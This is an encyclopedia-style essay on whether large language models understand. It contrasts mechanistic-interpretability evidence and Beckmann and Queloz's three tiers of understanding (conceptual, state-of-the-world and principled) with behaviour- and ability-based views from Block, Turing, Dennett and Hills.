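# Judging machine understanding in tiers by a model's internal mechanisms

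## What it means to look for understanding inside a model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that produce text. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether these models understand what they write. An attribution of understanding is the judgement that a system understands something, together with the grounds for that judgement. The usual grounds are the system's behaviour, which researchers measure by counting its correct answers to problems. A newer proposal draws on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the fullest version of this proposal, with three tiers of understanding that rise from concepts through facts to general principles.

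The proposal starts from the observation that two systems can give the same answers while one looks them up and the other works them out. A child who has memorised a multiplication table and a child who can multiply will do equally well on every question the table covers, but most teachers would hesitate to say that the first child understands multiplication.

### A machine with a stored reply to everything

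The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, pushed this observation to its limit. His target was the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought that the test leaned too heavily on the judge. People are easy to fool: when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a two-hundred-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge might also turn down a really intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judge and set a stricter condition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. (By "intelligent" he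 meant having thought or reason at all.)

He then described a machine that meets the condition. The number of conversations a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what some particular person would say, and records them on tape. The interrogator types sentence A. The machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The same method would work for a longer test, with a longer tape. This machine replies sensibly to anything, but in Block's judgement it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in its replies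 is that of the programmers who thought of them.

Block concluded that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He argued that this does not give the word "intelligent" a new meaning. In his example, a chess player named Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns Jones's method stops treating his games as a sign of genius, but still means the same thing by "intelligent". In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami replies that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

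Block's argument excludes only one kind of process. He imagined Martians who behave just like people but whose psychology works quite differently, and he thought it "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence. He wrote that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but he did not give a positive account of this richness and wished he could say more about it. Researchers who look for understanding inside neural networks are, in effect, trying to supply that account.

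Language models are not literally machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training material. A sceptic can still argue that a model may succeed by blending memorised examples, and so do well on problems close to those examples and badly elsewhere. Many mechanisms are possible between Block's tape and a general method, and good answers to familiar problems may not reveal which one the model used.

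### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Block wrote about intelligence, but accounts of understanding mostly start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts relate. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm and Wayne Riggs have defended similar views. Beckmann and Queloz build on this idea.

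Knowing isolated facts is not enough for understanding. A student may know that a dropped stone falls about 5 metres in one second, 20 in two and 45 in three without seeing that the distance grows with the square of the time. A student who sees this can also say how far the stone falls in two and a half seconds, or how far it would fall where gravity is weaker.

The weakness of this idea is that philosophers disagree about what "grasp" means. James Woodward explains it as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Others explain it as having a representation in the head that mirrors the connections, and some philosophers suspect that it requires conscious experience. These accounts lead to the same conclusion about the student but can lead to different conclusions about a machine.

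### Which system, which target, which relation

"Do language models understand?" is too vague a question to answer as it stands. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) replace it with "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target, and then ask what relation between S and T the word "understand" refers to.

Both blanks need to be filled in carefully. S might be a whole class of systems, such as all language models of a certain design, or one trained model with its learned settings frozen. It might also be that model with access to the internet, or the model and its human user taken together. T might be the meanings of English words, English syntax or the physics of falling bodies. A finding about how one trained model handles one bridge or one type of sum supports a claim about that system and that target, and broader claims need further evidence.

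Chen and colleagues distinguish two main families of accounts of what it is for a system to understand a target. On model-based accounts, a system understands a target because of its internal properties, such as representations or algorithms, while on ability-based accounts it understands because of what it can do. Either kind of account can add requirements, for instance that the system has had the right causal contact with the target or that it has certain experiences.

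In their example, two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances for a finite set of times. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. "Dr Benchmark" ranks LOOK-UP higher because he holds that understanding consists, wholly or in part, of test performance. "Dr Decode" treats the scores as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. They agree on every fact about the test but disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it.

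An ability-based account can still distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, because LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds when they are asked about a time missing from the table. Block ruled out this reply by stipulating that his tape covers every conversation that fits into the test. No real network has such a tape, so the strongest theoretical case against behavioural accounts never arises in quite that form in practice. Model-based accounts have a different problem. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person constantly misapplies it, and most people would not say that person understands the law. An internal structure has to contribute to what the system does before it can count as understanding, and much of the method of interpretability research is about showing that it does.

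### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", a good model gives a high probability to "be". Software then picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one.

The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that typically suppresses low values. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs the model on real text, measures how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across a vast quantity of text. After training, the weights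 stay fixed, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers produce for a particular text, so they change with every input. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of one point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. Each token enters as a list of numbers, at first the same in every context, and passes through a stack of blocks. Every block has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between positions in the text: in "The student chose the class because it was easy", it can bring information from "class" to the position of "it". The second, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms the numbers at each position separately, and it seems to do much of the work of recalling stored facts. Each part adds its result to the running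 list and overwrites nothing. Leaving aside some rescaling,

activation after a block = activation before it + attention output + perceptron output.

This sum matters for the research that follows because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of separate components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. We can't tell from this training how the finished model arrives at its predictions, because memorising phrases and working out the answer by an internal method both lower the prediction error. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model can only predict tokens because its developers trained it to do so.

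### The tools and what they can show

The basic unit of most internal evidence is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has a direction for furriness, for example, texts about cats and bears produce activations that lie much farther along it than texts about tax law do. If many features work this way, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of their directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength in the text.

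Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that the word "feature" can mean either a direction inside the model or the property in the world that the direction represents. Researchers can correctly find a direction that plays a clear role in the model but mistake what it represents, for example by labeling it "furriness" when it tracks animals of any kind.

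A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of the world's text seems to need far more features than that. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. If the directions for furriness and Gothic architecture are 85 degrees apart, a furriness feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.09 on Gothic architecture. The network's thresholds can filter out such a faint signal if few features are active at once. Because a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features, researchers learn little by inspecting neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways.

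Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to separate overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce a layer's activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. Its middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, and a training penalty keeps most of that middle layer at or near zero. Researchers then check which texts activate each feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. However, it does not by itself show that the model uses these features, and researchers dispute how reliable it is.

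A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property they have chosen in advance from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activations for thousands of sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammatical number. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and Millière and Buckner call this type of evidence merely correlational. A complicated probe can also learn to compute the property itself, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

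To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers intervene by changing an internal state or removing a part, then observe the effect on the output. They may strengthen or weaken a feature (steering), copy an activation from one run into another (patching), or remove a component (ablation). For example, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" needs the verb "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model's output depends on the information.

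Intervention has limits. If a model's behaviour changes after an intervention, researchers have found something that matters, but not necessarily the mechanism. For example, changing one direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet located. Interventions also still rely on behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers often infer what a component does from the change in the model's output.

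A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The textbook example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (units of the attention mechanism, several of which run in parallel in each layer). Suppose a text mentions a "Zorba Quint" and "Zorba" appears again a page later. The first head has added information to each position about the token just before it. The second head uses this information to find the position that followed the earlier "Zorba", and raises the probability of "Quint" as the next token. The circuit works for names that never occurred in training, so it cannot be retrieving a memorised phrase, although copying from earlier in the same text is a simple method.

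Of these tools, circuit analysis comes closest to distinguishing a system that works out its answers from one that looks them up, because a circuit describes the steps between input and output. It also takes the most work, and its results are often partial. Researchers may trace one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Most current methods explain the choice of only a single token, whereas an argument or a proof runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

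## The three-tier framework and the case for looking inside

Interpretability researchers have found features and circuits in many networks, but these findings do not by themselves settle whether the networks understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz offer a theory that connects such findings to understanding. They argue against what they call the deflationary view, on which a language model only tallies, at enormous scale, which words tend to follow which. Such a model writes "dog" after "The best pet is a" because "dog" often follows those words, and it needs no grasp of dogs or pets. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models work partly in this way and partly by reciting training text, but they think the same models also contain better mechanisms, which they sort into three tiers by what each mechanism connects.

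### What each tier connects

Conceptual understanding is the foundation. A model has it when a single internal feature responds to the many ways one thing or property can appear, and so connects them to that thing or property. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is active for both the bridge's name and the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark". Beckmann and Queloz also include the links that make up a concept's content, such as the link from "cat" to "mammal". They draw on a long philosophical tradition according to which nobody has the concept of a bachelor without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried".

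State-of-the-world understanding links features into facts. Marie Curie was a physicist, but the concept of Marie Curie doesn't guarantee this, and she might have become a lawyer. A model stores such a fact in learned weights, mostly in the perceptron layers. When the Marie Curie feature is strongly active, these weights also activate the feature for being a physicist. Since understanding has to fit the actual world, a model whose weights linked the Golden Gate Bridge to Los Angeles as its location would not understand where the bridge is. These links stay fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a dynamic variety, in which a model updates an internal picture of a situation that changes as the text goes on. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that tracks the board in the game of Othello although it receives only lists of moves.

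Principled understanding connects many facts to the rule behind them. A model has it when a circuit generates the right output for a class of inputs that the model would otherwise have to memorise one by one. The main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13. A system that has learned the rule no longer depends on stored cases and can handle new ones.

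A circuit at the level of principled understanding has to be general and unify a body of facts. The induction circuit can complete any repeated name, but Beckmann and Queloz place it below this level because it copies tokens and connects no facts.

### From connections to understanding

The argument for attributing understanding to models on these grounds has four steps:

1. To understand something is to grasp the connections within it.
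2. Language models contain structures that link appearances to things, things into facts, and facts to principles.
3. These structures do real work in the model: if researchers change them, the output changes in the corresponding way.
4. So models have the kind of internal organisation that understanding requires, and we can attribute the corresponding kind of understanding to them.

Step 1 is a familiar idea from epistemology. Many accounts add that the most important connections are explanatory ones, such as causes and laws. Steps 2 and 3 are empirical.

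The weak point is step 4, because step 1 is about grasping connections and step 2 is about containing them. A railway map contains the links between stations but doesn't understand the railway. Step 3 excludes the map, which does nothing with its links, but it doesn't exclude an automatic signalling system that routes trains by the same links, and few people would say that such a system understands the railway. Beckmann and Queloz respond that engineers put the links into a signalling system, whereas a network acquires its own in training, and they cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and gives a network's internal states their functions. They also argue that the adding circuit "functionally" meets the main conditions that epistemologists place on explanatory understanding. The geometry it relies on is true, it brings thousands of sums under one principle,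 and it gives correct answers to sums that were not in the training data. Someone who thinks that grasping involves more than this, such as conscious insight, will not accept step 4.

Beckmann and Queloz also state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction, they say that models can develop internal organisation that warrants attributing understanding "in a non-metaphorical, mechanistically grounded sense". In the abstract, they say that this organisation can underwrite "understanding-like unification". In the summary on Queloz's website, they say that the internal structures "are fruitfully compared" to forms of human understanding. The claim about comparison is hard to dispute, but the more interesting claim in the introduction depends on step 4.

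They do not think that a model understands whenever it answers well. When it relies purely on memorised answers or shallow shortcuts, they say it "clearly" fails to understand, and they think this is common. They also do not think that models understand as people do, because a model typically runs many mechanisms of very different quality on the same task at once and lacks the human drive to explain as much as possible by a few principles. They would therefore trust a model less than a person who gave the same answers. Their case rests on "crystallized" understanding, the use of principles that a model acquired in training, rather than "fluid" understanding, the discovery of new principles while it works on an unfamiliar problem.

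They therefore ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, and which tier of understanding those mechanisms reach, rather than judging language models as a class. The same model could recall the answer to one sum and calculate the answer to another.

### Whether the tiers form a hierarchy

Beckmann and Queloz describe the tiers as a hierarchy in which each builds on the ones before it. This is true by definition for the step from concepts to facts, because facts link features.

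The step from facts to principles is less secure, as the adding network shows. Researchers trained this one-layer transformer only on sums modulo 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and the finished network gets nearly all of them right. Beckmann and Queloz say that it "strikingly displays the hallmarks of principled understanding", so it belongs on the top tier. It has features in the technical sense, since it represents properties of the numbers as directions. But each number always enters as the same token, so a feature has no varied appearances to unify. The network also has no state-of-the-world understanding, at least by their definition, which requires connections that hold because of how the world happens to be. The sum 55 + 71 is necessarily 13 modulo 113. The network doesn't follow a changing situation either.

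Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the tiers apply within a subject. Here the facts are the entries of the addition table, and the network memorised the examples in its training data before it found a method. But the facts came first only in time, and the principle then replaced them. Once the circuit had formed, a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised examples, and the finished network produces the sums without storing the examples.

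The middle tier may even depend on the top one. To track an Othello board, a model has to work out which discs each move flips, using either the general rule for flipping or many local rules that imitate it. If it has the general rule, its middle-tier ability to track the board depends on a mechanism that looks like it belongs to the top tier.

A "higher" tier could mean one where a single internal structure covers more cases. A circuit covers thousands of sums and a feature covers any number of descriptions, but the link from Marie Curie to physics covers one fact, so on this reading facts would rank below concepts. "Higher" can't mean that the system understands more overall, since the adding network understands one operation at most, while a large model with millions of features and many facts but no adding circuit would understand far more of the world. Some subjects also have no top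 tier to reach. No principle generates the list of physicists, for example, so a human expert has to learn it name by name.

The tiers can still be read as a logical order, since a fact is made up of concepts and a principle ranges over facts. This orders the things a system can connect without ranking the systems themselves. A system can have principled understanding of a subject without passing through the tier beneath. Beckmann and Queloz also call the three tiers "varieties" of understanding, which fits better. Their longer scale does hold up as a ranking. It places recitation, word statistics and shortcuts below all three kinds of understanding, so the adding circuit ranks above a memorised table.

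### Why it matters how a system gets its answers

Beckmann and Queloz think that researchers cannot place a model on this scale by testing it without looking inside, because even broad success leaves open whether the model has a few unifying mechanisms or many shortcuts. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, develops this point into an argument against what he calls the black-box approach. He criticizes a study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They took ideas for tests from the psychology of intelligence, gave the model unusual tasks so that it could not just recite answers, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence.

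Grzankowski objects to judging language models with tests borrowed from psychology. When a child passes a test of whether she can tell that someone else has a false belief, psychologists can justifiably conclude that she is thinking, because they know from evolutionary biology and brain research that a child's brain works much as an adult's does. Similar background knowledge supports conclusions about a crow that bends a piece of straw to fetch food out of a bottle. No comparable knowledge supports the conclusion that GPT-4 is thinking when it passes a test, and its training on vast amounts of internet text is a reason to suspect another explanation. He has no objection to the idea of intelligence in silicon, or of intelligence very unlike ours, but he thinks researchers would need tests designed to find it.

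Grzankowski also objects that a system can imitate intelligence. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, was reading unintended cues from the people around him. One might reply that GPT-4 is flexible, unlike Hans and Block's machine. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a highly intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer them itself. The octopus is flexible, but it doesn't know what "coconut" means. In his view, it doesn't handle the signals *because of* what they mean.

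Grzankowski takes an account of this "because" from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a certain brain state in an animal reliably occurs when there is ripe fruit overhead. So far this is only a correlation. Now suppose the animal gets fed whenever that state leads it to reach up, and over time learning connects the state to the reaching because the state indicates fruit. Dretske holds that the state now represents fruit, and that this helps explain why the animal reaches. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the boiler, but an engineer gave the strip its job. Nobody assigns jobs to the internal states of a neural network. Training recruits them, much as learning does in the animal, so Grzankowski thinks a network could in principle have states with a meaning of their own.

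Grzankowski then compares two networks. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, correctly supplies "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. Researchers who traced the circuit found that it locates the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. It takes no account of who is giving and who is receiving, and Grzankowski calls the process "dumb". When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the altered board. If that result holds up, he thinks it is a real spark of intelligence. He calls his conclusion modest. He offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence, and he grants that Dretske's account is controversial.

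The comparison shows that a right answer can come from a poor process, and that the difference matters. But behaviour can sometimes reveal that difference. As Grzankowski recounts, investigators put blinkers on Hans and changed the questioner, and found that he depended on someone who knew the answer. Tests could also expose a machine that only discarded repeated names, because it would complete "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so she gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" instead of "John". A tester has to think of that sentence, though, which is much easier after seeing the circuit. This evidence suggests that inspection is a very good guide to which tests to run, but it doesn't support Grzankowski's stronger claim that the black-box method is "wrongheaded".

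### Other accounts that start from internal evidence

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use much of the same research to ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They collect five conditions that different philosophers have placed on mental representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, and interact as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Their structure must also mirror the structure of what they represent, as a map does, and they must have arisen through some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. They add that a system can meet such conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them a little.

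They do not conclude that models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence on such dispositions inconclusive, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, and current AI agents get their goals from their users. Strong internal evidence of representation is therefore not enough to answer their main question, which also requires evidence from behaviour.

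In a footnote, they match Beckmann and Queloz's tiers to their own conditions. Conceptual understanding corresponds roughly to information and structure, and principled understanding to ordinary reasoning, but they match nothing to state-of-the-world understanding. They also discuss the features for place and time, the Othello board and the adding circuit together under reasoning, while Beckmann and Queloz spread these over all three tiers. Where the boundaries fall seems to depend on the question a philosopher is using the evidence to answer.

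Beckmann extends the approach beyond text to models that generate video in *New horizons in machine understanding* (2025, *Synthese*). The article covers two kinds of understanding that epistemologists distinguish: explanatory understanding, of why something is so, and objectual understanding, of a subject as a whole. Beckmann and Queloz draw on it for the criteria by which the adding circuit counts as justified, which are wide scope, consistent use and simplicity. Budding uses a different concept in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. She treats this knowledge as a potential structure for causally explaining what a model does.

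In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly classes the framework as a "quasi-cognitive" account and objects that such accounts describe a system from its behaviour without grounding the description in mechanism. This is unfair to Beckmann and Queloz, who start from mechanisms. Kelly also objects that a system with an internal representation of spatial relations does not automatically understand space. This objection does apply to them, and is the same gap found at step 4. Kelly prefers to describe language models as systems that compress the patterns of human reasoning but, unlike a reasoner, do not base their claims on particular evidence.

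In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue instead that researchers should ground interpretability in behaviour. They consider attempts to match feature directions and circuits to states such as beliefs and desires "too fragile" to answer the questions that matter.

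## The view that behaviour and ability decide

Friedman and Duede's call to put behaviour first belongs to an older tradition. People judge that a colleague understands the accounts when she answers questions about them and spots mistakes, without looking inside her head. Philosophers in this tradition see no reason to hold machines to a different standard, though they disagree about why behaviour is enough.

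### Judging machines as we judge people

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing defended his test against an objection from Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this demand, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people keep to what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to accept the test rather than give up the convention.

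Turing compared his test to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A gramophone record of a sonnet couldn't answer such questions, and Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine's answers as "an easy contrivance".

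Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with his test. He did not claim that thinking consists in passing the test. He argued that anyone who accepts behaviour as good enough evidence of thinking in people needs a reason to refuse it in machines.

Moore's *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) offers such a reason. When Alisha texts Bowen that she is unhappy and he asks why, she doesn't need to check inside his head, because she can assume that his internal representations and learning biases resemble her own, which she can't assume about a chatbot. Moore concludes that behavioural tests are necessary for attributing understanding but may not be sufficient. This weakens Turing's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a probing viva still rules out many poor explanations of a machine's success, whatever the machine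 is like inside.

### The attribution that predicts best

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made a bolder claim than Turing's, because he said what it is to have a belief. He describes three ways to predict what an object will do. One can apply physics to it. One can assume that it will work as its designers intended, as people do with an alarm clock when they don't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this last method the intentional strategy, and he says that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

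This seems far too generous, because the strategy also works on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictions about it that we didn't already have. With people, animals and some computers, the strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

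He also answers an objection from Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict human beings particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs. People might then seem to be believers only to less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way. Someone who tracks only the particles doesn't see what these movements have in common. Similarly, a complete record of a language model's activations could leave out the patterns that matter for deciding what it believes.

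For Dennett, behaviour decides whether a system has beliefs, but only certain kinds of system could behave as a believer does. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to predict by supposing that it believes the room is cold, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do. Dennett concludes that his apparently shallow criterion "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

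van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply this approach to chatbots and to understanding. They begin with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. If a fluent speaker took his place, they argue, nothing would change for the people outside, and critics who say that the room lacks "real" understanding seldom explain what that is. We say that a woman running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus because this makes sense of her running and predicts that she will wave to the driver. Users do something similar when they say that a chatbot has confused one thing with another. For landing a rover on Mars, physical models work better.

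Dennett thinks that the success of the intentional strategy is an objective fact about the system. Van Dijk and colleagues say that attributing mental states depends on its value to us, "not on whether mental states are actual properties of the entities at issue". They allow that scientists, who also want their theories to be simple, broad and consistent with other accepted theories, might reject an attribution that helps everybody else. This makes their position easy to accept but a weak answer to whether a model understands. A model could understand for its users but not for a laboratory, and there would be nothing further to find out.

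### Understanding why as a set of abilities

Turing and Dennett wrote mainly about thinking and belief, while the philosopher Alison Hills deals with understanding itself in *Understanding Why* (2016). She argues that understanding why something is so takes more than correctly believing the reason. A person who understands has the relationship between the fact and its reason "under [their] control". They can explain the fact, infer it on learning the reason, and do the same in similar cases. For example, someone who has read that ice floats on water because it is less dense can repeat the sentence. If they understand it, they can also work out that ice will sink in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice.

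An examiner can test for all of these abilities, so the account is easy to apply to machines. It also has a precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Chen and colleagues explain that philosophers have extended this idea to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts.

Epistemologists disagree about what kind of ability this is. In *Understanding*, Sullivan accepts that understanding includes the abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. But she denies that these abilities are practical know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and thinks ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same cognitive abilities. If she is right, a system that truly knows an explanation may need little more to understand it.

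Ability accounts are hard to apply in practice because testers observe performances and have to infer an ability from them. Chen and colleagues return to EQUATION, their system that computes how far an object falls. If it predicts well for a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only falling objects in a vacuum. More tests narrow the possibilities, but any ability worth attributing covers cases that nobody has tried. Performance can also hide an ability that other conditions would reveal, or exaggerate one, especially when developers have optimised a system for a popular benchmark. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend putting each question in several paraphrases and sampling many answers to it, because a single output is a poor guide to what a model can do.

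### How these views handle the stored-reply machine

Block's machine, which can hold any hour-long conversation by looking up its replies on a tape, is the hardest case for all these views. It would pass Turing's viva, because the tape includes his exchange about Christmas. An interrogator who treated it as a rational partner would predict its replies as well as she predicts anyone's, so it is a believer on a literal reading of Dennett's definition. Within the hour it can also explain, infer and deal with new cases, as Hills requires.

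One response is to accept the result. Block describes how functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, defend their view this way. They say that a good friend whose head turned out to contain a crowd of tiny people doing the work of a brain would be no less intelligent, because internal differences that affect neither actual nor possible behaviour don't matter. Someone could consistently say the same about the tape, but they would have to accept that it understands why ice floats.

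A more popular reply is that no such machine could exist. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests. He answers it in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*. For a rough estimate of the size needed, suppose that a judge types 20 words a minute and has only two sensible choices for each word. In five minutes she could type any of 2¹⁰⁰ messages, or about 10³⁰. In an hour she could type any of 2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turing had in mind a machine that stored about 10⁹ binary digits, too few to hold the replies for even the five-minute version. A real machine that passes must therefore work out its replies from something much smaller than a list of them.

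This doesn't refute Block, because his argument concerns what it takes to be intelligent, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition. Also, if good performance matters because it shows that the machine can't be using a tape, then behaviour is evidence about the machine's internal workings, and Block is right that those workings matter. Size limits rule out only complete memorisation, so a machine could still rely on a mix of stored fragments and shortcuts.

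Defenders of ability accounts can appeal instead to counterfactual tests of what the system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. LOOK-UP, the table of measured distances, fails these tests, but Block's tape fails only at minute 61, when a person would carry on talking. Block can supply a longer tape, but that is a different machine, and it would run out too. Even so, it would be odd if the failure at minute 61 were what showed that the machine understood nothing at minute 10.

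In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour. He compares it to a man who courts a woman by reciting poetry that somebody whispers to him. The comparison is good, but it may help Block more than Ben-Yami, because the trouble with the suitor is that his lines come from someone else, which is a fact about how he produces them.

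### The fragility of internal attributions

Friedman and Duede criticise a common procedure for finding mental states inside language models, though they do not offer their own definition of belief or understanding. In this procedure, a philosopher lists the conditions for being a belief, a desire or an intention, and researchers look for an internal state that meets them. If they find one, they conclude that the model has that mental state. Friedman and Duede think this is too fragile because quite different states can meet the same conditions.

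Their first example is truth probes, which researchers train to separate true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". Levinstein and Herrmann found that one early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, although Bürger and colleagues concluded that a model has two truth-related directions, one general and the other sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. But a probe that works on every test sentence might still be detecting something other than truth, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence, because sentences with one property nearly always have the other.

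Even a reliable truth direction wouldn't show that the model believes anything. A defence lawyer may assume for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to fit with the lawyer's other commitments, so an internal state could meet the usual conditions for belief and still be only acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation, since belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are precise enough to detect this difference.

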